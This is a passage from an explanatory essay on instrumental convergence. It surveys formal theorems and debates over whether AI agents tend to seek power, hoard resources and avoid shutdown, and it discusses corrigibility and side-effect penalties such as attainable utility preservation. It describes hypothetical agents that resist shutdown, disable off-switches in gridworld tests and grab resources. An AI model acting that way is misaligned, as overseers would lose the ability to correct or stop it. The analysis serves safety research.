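Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several limits of their model. It divides space into regions that can affect each other only through the agent's resources, but real space has no natural boundaries between regions. The agent also always finds the best strategy, which would require it to know almost everything about its world. A real system would have to approximate the best strategy, and the theorems do not show which strategies it would find. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a sufficiently powerful system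 would take the same resources if it could work out how.

The model also treats the agent as separate from its world, so it can represent self-preservation only crudely. For example, an analyst can represent death as a state after which the agent's actions have no effect. The theorems therefore support the argument about acquiring resources better than they support the rest of the two lists.

### Checking a proposed step

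To show that many goals favour a step, the analyst has to show that for most of them no plan that leaves it out is better. A common mistake is to compare the step only with doing nothing. LessWrong gives the example of someone who could get to San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. Buying it is better than staying at home if the only goal is to get there, but another seller charges $400, and anyone with other uses for the money would buy the cheaper ticket.

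Specific steps are more likely to fail this test. For many goals, it is hard to find a better step than "acquire resources", but easy to improve on "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes". The test also applies to the suggestion that advanced AI systems would trade with people because trade serves almost any goal. Trade may produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but a system that could get more by force would have no instrumental reason to trade. Similarly, the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trades only while trade brings in more than taking resources by force or other means.

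An agent that takes a step toward a goal doesn't necessarily want the step for its own sake. Nearly everyone on a plane bought a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips can acquire metal without valuing metal itself. If it did value metal itself, it might keep the metal instead of making paperclips. But agents do sometimes develop a separate drive to take such a step. Evolution gave people curiosity, for example, so they often seek information that serves no other goal.

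The agent must also be able to find the step. According to LessWrong, a program will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that more computing power helps it achieve more. Training can also lead a program to acquire computing power without this understanding, by rewarding whatever the program did before it got more, so that the program repeats those actions.

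Even a step that nearly always helps has exceptions. A chess program usually protects its pawns because losing them makes winning less likely, but it has no rule against losing them and will sacrifice one to force checkmate. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips would not dismantle a paperclip factory for its metal while the factory could still make more paperclips than the metal would yield.

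Other things the agent values can outweigh a step's benefits. Arbital's *Instrumental pressure* describes an agent that values each paperclip at 1 point and could make 1,000 of them from the material in a human body. If the agent also counts killing a person as a loss of 1,000,000 points, killing someone for paperclips would net −999,000 points, so the agent will not do it. But it still has a reason to look for a way to get the material without killing anyone, even one that produced only 900 paperclips. An analyst who lists only the steps the agent will take now would miss that reason, and might not foresee what the agent would do if such a way became available.

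## Estimating how many goals share a constraint

There are infinitely many possible goals, so nobody can test a claim about "almost any goal" by checking each one. An analyst has to choose a set of goals and decide how much weight to give each, and both choices can change the answer.

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second leads to a choice between outcomes B and C. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest utility, so the second door is the better choice for two thirds of goals.

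This result depends on the agent being able to choose between B and C after taking the second door. If the door led to a coin toss between them instead, the agent would compare A with the average of B and C. With a symmetric distribution, such as the normal distribution, the second door would then be better for only half of goals.

The share of goals that require the second door also depends on the kind of goal. With three outcomes there are eight threshold goals, one for each set of outcomes the agent might accept. Three of them require the second door and one requires the first. The agent can meet another three through either door, and it cannot meet the last, under which no outcome is acceptable. If all eight count equally, only three eighths require the second door. The result also depends on how the outcomes are described. Dividing C into two outcomes would raise the share of utility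 functions that favour the second door from two thirds to three quarters, even though what is behind the door would be the same.

### Power as average achievable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a much more general version of the two-door result. It uses a Markov decision process, in which the agent always sees the current state, and that state and the agent's action together determine the probability of each next state. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent maximises its total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

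Let V(s, R) be the most the agent can expect to collect from state s if its reward function is R. The power of a state is, roughly, the average of V over many reward functions. The exact definition is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over R of (V(s, R) − R(s)).

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

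Suppose the reward for each state is drawn at random from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there, the power is n/(n + 1), the average of the largest of n draws. A second option therefore adds about 0.17 to the power, but an eleventh adds less than 0.01.

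This definition assumes that the agent can find the best strategy. Turner and colleagues point out that one of your possible strategies is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They therefore offer a second version, which averages the value of the strategies the agent would actually find. By that measure, an agent can gain power just by learning how its environment works.

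### Swapping rewards between states

An average over reward functions depends on how likely each one is. For example, if the only possible reward function rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, and the second door is the better choice in four of them.

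When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that among the permutations of any reward function, at least as many favour that action as favour the alternative. This definition allows a tie, so it can be much weaker than "nearly all".

The proof requires a symmetry in the environment. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each direction leads to states it can't reach by going the other way. Suppose also that each state on the left can be paired with one on the right, so that everything the agent could do after going left has a counterpart after going right. If a reward function favours going left, swapping the rewards within each pair produces one that favours going right. Different reward functions have different swapped versions, so at least as many favour right as left. If going right also gives the agent an option that has no counterpart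 on the left and is uniquely best for some reward function, it is no longer true that at least as many favour left as right.

If an agent discounts the future, the counterparts have to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments are that regular. The condition is easier to meet if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then only the states where it could end up have to match.

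If a robot can either shut down or stay forever in any of 99 other states, all with different rewards, shutting down is best under only 1 in 100 permutations of those rewards. The same is true of each of the other states, so under most reward functions it also isn't best to stay forever in one particular corner of a room. But the robot can pass through that corner on its way somewhere else, while it can't leave shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid being shut down.

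An action can lead to a state with more power and still be less likely to be best. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is best with probability 2/3, because the first state is a detour for most reward functions.

### Agents that do not maximise

Real agents rarely find the best strategy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument can still apply to them. It requires only that changing an agent's settings, such as its utility function or the rewards programmers use to train it, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another.

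Suppose that for every setting that makes an agent choose A, n permutations of that setting make it choose an alternative instead, and that none of these permutations is counted twice. Then at least n times as many permutations make the agent choose an alternative as make it choose A. In the example of the two doors, n is 2.

Turner and Tadepalli work through several ways of choosing among three outcomes with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. The minimiser picks the worst outcome. The Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e to the power of its utility. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. Applying their figures to the two doors gives these chances of choosing the second.

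| Utility of A | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The averages are equal because each outcome has each utility equally often across all the permutations, so any rule that considers only utilities picks each outcome a third of the time. Even an agent that picks an outcome at random and then goes to it uses the second door two thirds of the time. The tendency therefore depends on how many outcomes lie behind each door, and is not evidence of how well the agent pursues its goal. It disappears for an agent that takes the first door whatever its settings, or that picks a door at random.

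The count also depends on what the goals are about. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If the goals are about the first action, four fifths of them are best met by doing something else. But if climbing down were the only way to survive, most goals about what is on the screen 1,000 steps later would be best met by climbing down, because a surviving player can reach many more screens.

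Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that more capable training methods are easier to redirect. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, did not learn to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so changing the rewards could not redirect it to outcomes outside that room. A method that explores further can learn to stay in the first room for a key or leave it for a sword, depending on which has the higher reward. They speculate that as training methods improve, more reward functions will produce agents that seek power.

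Turner's assessment has changed. In the introduction to a 2022 doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. In May 2023, Turner added a note to an earlier post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. Reward changes how a system behaves, but the trained system does not necessarily have reward as its goal. Turner added that the work with Tadepalli is more realistic about this. Even so, that work can predict the behaviour of trained agents only if different rewards give them correspondingly different goals, which Turner and Tadepalli describe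 as speculation.

### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow begins with single decisions, where the agent chooses once and then waits for the result. A desire function assigns a number to each way the world might be. Gallow draws these numbers independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average.

If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one, and random desires are equally likely to favour either. This is because every set of desires has a mirror image, in which a world valued 3 points above the average is instead valued 3 points below it. The mirror image is just as likely as the original and reverses the agent's preference between the two acts.

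This is consistent with the two-door result. "Go through the second door" covers two plans, one ending in B and the other in C. A is better than B for half of desires and better than C for half, but better than both for only a third.

Gallow's next result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If the description records which act the agent chose, any act can be uniquely best, because the agent might simply want to have performed it. This is no longer true under a coarser description. For example, an act with an uncertain result can't be uniquely best if the agent could also get each possible result for certain. Gallow argues that real decisions need the finer description. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π may object to taking over the world because doing so would interrupt the calculation.

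With the finer description, each of n available acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best. An act beats each of its n − 1 rivals with probability 1/2, and having beaten some of them makes it more likely to beat the rest. The chance is at least 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. If the desires all came from the same distribution, three equally uncertain acts would each have a one-third chance.

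Random desires favour some kinds of act over others. If the values of the results are drawn from one normal distribution, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be best. Suppose one act has a certain result, a second has two equally likely results, and a third has four. Their probabilities of being best are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Averaging over several results pulls an act's value toward the middle, so the certain act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

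An agent with random desires is also more likely to favour acts that leave it more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If it cares only about which prize it gets, there is a 90% chance that it should wait on the first day, because nine of the ten prizes come later. Both agents that choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it and agents that predict their later choices and work backward have this bias, though its size may differ between them.

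The remaining bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent that keeps its desires can choose prize a or prize b, while one that changes them will choose a. Even if the agent also cares about whether its desires change, it is comparing one outcome with the better of two others, as in the two-door problem. If the values of the three outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution, two thirds of possible desires favour keeping them.

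Gallow finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources, improving one's own reasoning or surviving. Improving one's reasoning could leave more to chance, because the results may be hard to predict. On survival, Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option, because more of the available plans begin that way. An agent that seeks further choices can therefore take a greater risk of dying.

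A bias also doesn't make any particular act likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to choose either.

### Ranking positions by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that Gallow doubts. Tarsney models an agent moving through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events, where each path ends in an outcome. Every strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries from the first.

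The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is randomly generated. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. The probability distribution over utility functions must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible utility functions some probability, and give total indifference zero probability. A ranking of positions can then be convergent in three senses, which differ in strength. Each sense concerns the agent's choice between two positions and must hold for every such distribution.

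- **Weak:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other.
- **Strict:** it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- **Absolute:** it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

The strength depends on what "wider range" means.

| How the more powerful position compares | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers all the other's lotteries and more | Strict |
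| Its lotteries surround all the other's | Absolute |
| It offers all the other's lotteries and more, once we swap some outcomes | Weak |
| Its lotteries surround all the other's, once we swap some outcomes | Strict |

The first row compares a position that offers a choice between A and B with one that offers only A. Half of agents prefer B and take the choice. The rest get A either way and pick a position at random, so 75% take the choice overall. The second row compares an even lottery over three outcomes with a position where the agent can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/4 each. Every agent that is not indifferent between all three outcomes prefers the second position, because there it can make its favourite more likely.

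The third row is weaker because extra lotteries may all help the same agents. Suppose one position gives A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Both lotteries in the second position shift probability from A to B, so only the half of agents that prefer B to A choose it.

Gallow objected that if power is defined as an ability to pursue one's ends with no drawbacks, it is trivially useful, just as birthday candles with no drawbacks would be. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative. If a position is more powerful in the sense of the second row, every agent that is not indifferent would accept some small risk to reach it. The results also give some support to the claim that survival is a convergent goal. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and if a living agent could get the same lottery by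 doing nothing, survival offers at least as much as death. Gallow's roulette example does not contradict this, because an agent who takes the safe option in that example also gives up later choices.

The main limit of Tarsney's approach is that these rankings leave many pairs of positions unranked. The proof that no complete ranking would work compares two kinds of power, "protect" and "promote". With four outcomes, "protect" lets the agent eliminate one and leaves the other three equally likely, while "promote" lets it raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. For threshold goals, the agent's best chance of success depends on how many outcomes it accepts.

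| Outcomes the agent accepts | Protect | Promote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5/6 |

An agent that is hard to please should choose to promote, and one that is easy to please should choose to protect. A distribution that nearly always produces agents of one type can still meet all of Tarsney's conditions. So even if we have no idea which outcomes a random agent likes, we can't tell which position it is more likely to choose until we know something about how easy it is to please. Therefore, no complete ranking of positions can be even weakly convergent.

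This matters less if the agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could be in a better position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. On a scale where its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, an agent with prospects worth 0.3 would, to gain absolute power, accept up to a 70% chance of the worst outcome. If its prospects were already worth 0.95, it would accept at most a 5% chance. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about systems in a world where many agents limit each other, as people do now.

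### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom infers that because certain instrumental goals are useful, many agents are likely to pursue them. Both Gallow and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, object to this inference. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't try to become a billionaire, because the time it would take is worth more. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

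A small penalty for choosing the second door can reverse the two-door result. Suppose each utility is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and choosing the second door subtracts 0.2 from the agent's utility. The share of goals that favour the second door then falls from 67% to 47%. If the second door led to a choice among 99 outcomes, the same penalty would lower the share from 99% to 79%. This fits Tarsney's view that convergence predicts more when an agent stands to gain a great deal of power.

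Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization.** Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that predictions of disaster from power-seeking AI depend on the last claim, but that the evidence mostly supports the first. He focuses on Turner and colleagues' model because most later theorems about power-seeking build on it.

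One objection is that the model is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent might do in order to save whales or benefit people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents which care about the distant future would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Gallow adds that eliminating people could reduce an agent's later choices, since other agents create many of the decisions it faces. Tarsney's work on near-absolute power supplies part of the missing argument but does not show that one agent's power must come at another's expense. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone's choice of toppings, they all have absolute power over the order. Tarsney thinks it plausible that power is at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves a formal treatment to later work.

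Another objection is to the counting itself. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it might do something like count sheep. In the two-door example, replacing A with ten such states would put ten of the twelve outcomes behind the first door, so five sixths of goals would favour that door. If agents would really choose this way, designers could make them safe by adding more dream states. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much alike. But then the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

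This objection seems right about arguments that only count states. A defender can still argue that real alternatives to shutdown differ in ways that affect how well many goals are achieved, but that requires evidence about the goals. Tarsney's first two ways of comparing positions avoid the problem because they do not swap outcomes. They do not rank Dreamland above the other options, however many dreams it contains, because an agent in Dreamland can't bring about what happens outside it.

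Thorstad's remaining objection is that permutations of an agent's values may be a poor guide to what it could easily have valued. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one that Thorstad was likely to have. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour a crime without making Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Training might similarly make some goals much more likely than others.

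Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic about systems that understand what people want. When the language model GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Turner's thesis had already countered this kind of argument by noting that a system can know what people want without being motivated to do it. GPT-4o's reply shows that it did not take the instruction literally, but one reply in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could act.

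Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, or that power-seeking will be catastrophic, but notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's criticisms show that estimating that chance requires evidence about how developers train such systems and what goals result, but they don't show that the chance is low.

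### A checklist for claims about most goals

Suppose someone claims that most goals give an AI system a reason to resist shutdown. These questions help to test the claim.

- **Which goals?** Find out whether they are about final outcomes only or also about the agent's own conduct. An agent might dislike resisting people for its own sake. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider such a dislike no more likely than a liking for it. If so, goals about conduct would weaken any prediction without necessarily reversing it.
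- **What weights?** Equal weights suit an observer who knows nothing about the agent. Suppose instead that training gives nine systems in ten a goal that shutdown serves best, and the tenth a random goal that favours resisting with probability 2/3. Only about 7% of the systems would then have a reason to resist.
- **Which decision?** List what the system can reach, what it knows how to do, and what resisting would cost. Gallow spreads probabilities over desires but knows of no natural way to spread them over decisions, so a result for one decision may not apply to the next.
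- **Compared with what?** Resisting may be better than shutting down at once but worse than asking for a delay. Nor can we always combine results about pairs of options. As Turner and colleagues note, if most permutations rank the first option below the second, and most rank the second below the third, these may be different permutations. It does not follow that most of them put all three in that order.

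## Constraints that a subgoal takes over from the larger goal

A subgoal is an instrumental goal within a larger plan, so an agent pursuing one has to avoid making the rest of the plan much harder. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that this makes instrumental goals safer than final ones, since an agent pursuing a final goal can wreck anything the goal doesn't depend on. In their example, someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if they run out of cocoa and go to buy some, they mustn't smash the eggs in their hurry, because they still need the eggs.

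Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* treats this as an ordinary part of planning. An agent has to take each step in a way that leaves it able to take later ones.

### A formal version

Wentworth and Lorell leave the exact form of these constraints to later research, but a simple version follows from the methods for checking resources. Let H be the set of subgoals that will remain once the agent has achieved the present one. Let V(H) be the set of states from which it can still achieve everything in H. If an action a achieves the present subgoal and leads to state s′, then

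a is admissible only if s′ is in V(H).

If the results are uncertain, the chance of achieving the present subgoal and then everything in H must be at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a baker has 4 eggs, €10, and the use of a shared oven for the next 120 minutes. Once the baker has cocoa, the cake will take 3 eggs, 80 minutes and a €3 oven fee. Nobody nearby sells eggs.

| Way of getting cocoa | Eggs left | Money left | Minutes left | Cake still possible |
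|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the corner shop | 4 | €6 | 90 | Yes |
| Swap one egg with a neighbour | 3 | €10 | 115 | Yes |
| Swap two eggs with a neighbour | 2 | €10 | 115 | No |
| Take a taxi to the supermarket | 4 | €1 | 105 | No |
| Walk to a distant market | 4 | €8 | 60 | No |
| Rush to the shop, knocking over the eggs | 0 | €6 | 100 | No |

If cocoa were the final goal, H would be empty and all six ways would be admissible. The goal of baking the cake rules out four of them. The baker can spare one egg, so the constraint does not forbid trading any eggs at all. It also depends on what the baker can replace. If the corner shop sold eggs for €1 each, the baker could swap two eggs for cocoa, make the 30-minute trip to buy another, and still have 85 minutes for the cake.

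The formula also shows that the constraint comes from the unfinished steps. Taking the cake out of the oven is a step toward the final goal too, but no steps remain after it, so the baker can then wreck the kitchen. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post makes the related suggestion that the cake example works because the larger goal produces several subgoals and none is important enough to override the others.

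### Unknown orders and other cooks

In Wentworth and Lorell's second example, a chef cares only about a restaurant's long-term success, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so the constraint has to protect a range of possible subgoals.

Suppose the kitchen has 6 eggs and no way to get more before the next order. That order has a 50% chance of being an omelette (3 eggs), a 30% chance of being a custard (2 eggs), and a 20% chance of being a soup (no eggs).

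| Eggs used in the cake | Eggs left | Chance that the kitchen can fill the next order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% |

With a 10% risk limit, the chef has to use the three-egg recipe.

The restaurant also has other cooks, who need to know where things are. If a chef puts the eggs in an unusual place, the others can no longer take them from the shelf and may waste time searching, even though the eggs are intact. The chef should therefore put the eggs back where the others expect them or say where they are. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that instrumental goals come with constraints to be predictable and to make information visible.

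This changes what follows from instrumental convergence. Many goals in the restaurant require clean plates, counter space and money. On the usual argument, a cook who cares only about one cake has a reason to seize these things early, even if that hinders the other cooks. A cook who cares about the restaurant has a reason to leave them available, and to provide more of them when that is easy, for example by wiping down a counter. Suppose there is one spare pan, which the cook has a 10% chance of needing and a colleague has an 80% chance of needing. The first kind of cook takes it. The second knows just as well that pans are useful for many goals, but leaves it because the colleague's dish is also part of their goal.

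### Doing without a final goal

So far, these constraints only keep a cook from obstructing people who work for the same restaurant. The cook could still ruin a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth and Lorell try to extend the restraint to everyone. If plates, counter space and money are the only important things that most goals in the restaurant require, a cook who doesn't interfere with them will rarely obstruct anyone there, whatever that person wants. Likewise, an agent that didn't interfere with the things most goals in the world require would rarely obstruct anyone.

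They then suggest dropping the final goal. A general-purpose mind has to handle subgoals within subgoals anyway, so its top goal could be the same kind of goal. They expect such an AI system to be corrigible, which roughly means it would let people correct it or shut it down. They also like that its restraint and openness would come from one idea rather than a list of rules.

A critic in the discussion objects that the cooks already share an aim. Agents that know this will want to coordinate and make their actions easy to follow, so the example can be explained without instrumental goals. The critic expects an agent with only such constraints to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and sees no reason for it to respect agents with other final goals.

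Wentworth and Lorell reply that their argument is about subgoals, not the subagents the critic has in mind. Each subgoal is an optimisation problem with constraints that prevent interference with the others. They hope that many subgoals of many final goals will share roughly the same constraints, so that an agent can follow them without knowing the final goal. Such an agent might still build robots on a large scale, but only in ways that don't disrupt other plans, and it would make the robots available for those plans.

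This answers the objection only for goals that the agent takes into account, because V(H) doesn't cover goals outside H. As one reader notes, a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another describes camping in the woods with a friend who played loud dance music at night. The other campers saw no harm because nobody was within hundreds of metres, but the reader worried about the squirrels and pigeons. Convergence can't settle that disagreement, because the campers first have to decide whether the animals' goals count. Another reader suggests that the idea might still let designers specify a goal less precisely, and this more modest claim seems reasonable.

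It is also unclear what an agent with only constraints would do. A cook can stand still all day without breaking any of the kitchen's constraints. One reader pictures goals as points, with an arrow from each goal to the goal it serves. If the number of goals is finite and none is final, some of the arrows must form a loop. For example, an agent might want A in order to do B, and B in order to do A. A more practical version would let people supply the tasks and use the constraints only to limit how the agent carries them out.

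An agent may also need to consider the final goal to judge when interfering with other subgoals is worthwhile. For example, a head chef might close the restaurant for renovation, which stops the other cooks from cooking there for weeks. That could be right for the restaurant, but a rule that always protected the other cooks' subgoals would forbid it.

Some readers doubt that the argument works in a conflict. An agent with an adversary has reasons to be unpredictable, trust less and grab resources quickly, and weapons such as bombs destroy whatever is nearby. Another reader thinks the argument fails once any agent has a decisive advantage, because nobody else's goals can then constrain it. This objection is right if the agent holds back only because others could resist, but less convincing if it holds back because of its own larger goal. For example, a chef with the only key to the kitchen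 would still save eggs for tomorrow's orders.

### Fixed limits or internal prices

The critic distinguishes two ways to stop a subgoal from damaging the larger plan. One is to check each action against the final goal, which an agent without a final goal cannot do. The other is to limit every subgoal to local, reversible changes. Limiting changes this way saves work when an agent pursues many subgoals at once. With ten subgoals and three ways of achieving each, the agent would have to check 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations against the final goal, but only 30 single actions against the limits.

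However, the critic thinks that constraints are usually either brittle or crippling. In the kitchen, "never reduce what is available" would forbid baking, while "leave at least three eggs" would let a cook pour away the milk. The critic would prefer an agent that has a rough sense of how reversible its actions should be and asks a person, its principal, when it might be going too far. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an agent whose overriding objective is to empower its designated principals to guide, correct and control it. Both proposals rely on a principal, which Wentworth and Lorell's agent need not have.

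Another reader suggests that internal prices could express the constraints. An AI that ran the whole economy but could not plan every robot's movements jointly might assign prices to iron ore and robot-hours in an imaginary market. It would look for local ways to "make money" and adjust the prices as it went. It could also invent pollution allowances and price them. Being corrigible would then mean something like respecting a system of virtual property rights. Wentworth and Lorell accept this version and say that they don't particularly expect hard constraints. They hope that many final goals would lead to similar property rights.

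The restaurant's eggs show the advantage of prices over a risk limit. Using a fourth egg in the cake has a 50% chance of losing an omelette order, so if each order earns €10, that egg is priced at €5. The fifth is priced at €3, for the custard. A chef who accepts at most a 10% risk of losing an order can never use the fourth egg, but one who follows prices will use it if it adds more than €5 to the cake's value.

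Such prices don't always exist or stay stable. One reader cites theorems from economics that link efficient allocations to market prices, but these theorems assume, among other things, that one person's demand does not depend on what others have. Demand for a luxury bag can violate this assumption. A rich person buys the bag and a poorer person copies them. The rich person then loses interest, and so does the poorer one, which makes the bag exclusive again. The reader adds that some harms may be too hard to price, such as damage to the agent's reputation among people who react in complex ways. In those cases it may be better to set cautious limits and consider exceptions one at a time.

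Internal prices, like shadow prices, depend on the restaurant's objective, so they also don't reflect the wants of outsiders who can't pay. An egg that only such a stranger wants is worth nothing to the restaurant.

Nobody in the discussion tests the proposal. Wentworth and Lorell suggest training AI systems to work with many copies of themselves on shared tasks. One reader had already tried splitting personal goals into smaller and smaller subgoals to see whether the subgoals formed natural units with few side effects. The subgoals did not, though the reader considers this weak evidence.

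### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes an older method that gives an agent a reason to keep options open for goals it doesn't have. The method is meant to prevent damage that designers did not think to forbid. For example, a factory robot might break expensive equipment because its reward function doesn't mention the equipment, and correcting the reward function afterwards would not repair the damage.

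Their agent has a main reward function R and several auxiliary ones, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent can expect to collect under auxiliary reward i if it takes action a in state s and then does its best for that reward. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises a modified reward,

R(s, a) − λ × (the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and doing nothing would leave the agent able to collect 4 under one and 6 under the other. If pushing a crate into a corner lowers the 4 to 1, the total change is 3 out of 10. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 0.2 from its reward.

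Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids. In one test, the agent can reach its target quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate gets stuck for good, or it can take a slightly longer route. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent avoid trapping the crate, although nobody had specified that crates matter. On the podcast AXRP, Turner explained that a change in an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to come with a similar change in its ability to achieve others. An agent that dies can't achieve either of two goals, and one that becomes faster can probably achieve both more easily. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random auxiliary reward worked in larger environments.

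The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone would allow an agent to hide from people it expects to shut it down, since hiding would increase what it can achieve. This method therefore discourages the cook from freeing up counter space, insofar as the space would also help with other tasks.

The method also measures what the agent can do, while the restaurant argument is about what others can do. A broken vase, for example, is bad mainly because people can no longer use it. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised this problem with Turner, he replied that people's possible actions are much harder to specify than a robot's. *Be Considerate* (2021) instead rewards an agent for what other agents will be able to do later.

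The tests partly support the worry about brittle and crippling constraints. In most of them, reaching the target earns 1 point and ends the run, after which the agent can collect nothing under any auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing is then λ, so the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing and never does so if λ is above 1.

The penalty can also be far too small. In another test, an off-switch ends the run unless the agent disables it within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250, while doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, and the version of the method that learned without a model of its environment failed this test. Turner and colleagues propose comparing what would happen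 if the agent did nothing for several steps after each choice, which shows that it would be shut down if it had left the switch alone but not if it had disabled it.

Choosing what counts as doing nothing is also a problem. Filan described an agent that opens a door to leave a house, letting in wind that will break a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing means letting the vase break. Closing the door would preserve more abilities than doing nothing, so the method penalizes the agent for closing it. Turner knew of no clean solution and had also become less hopeful about using the method to control very powerful systems, partly because competing companies would be tempted to weaken the penalty to get more done.

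### Later work

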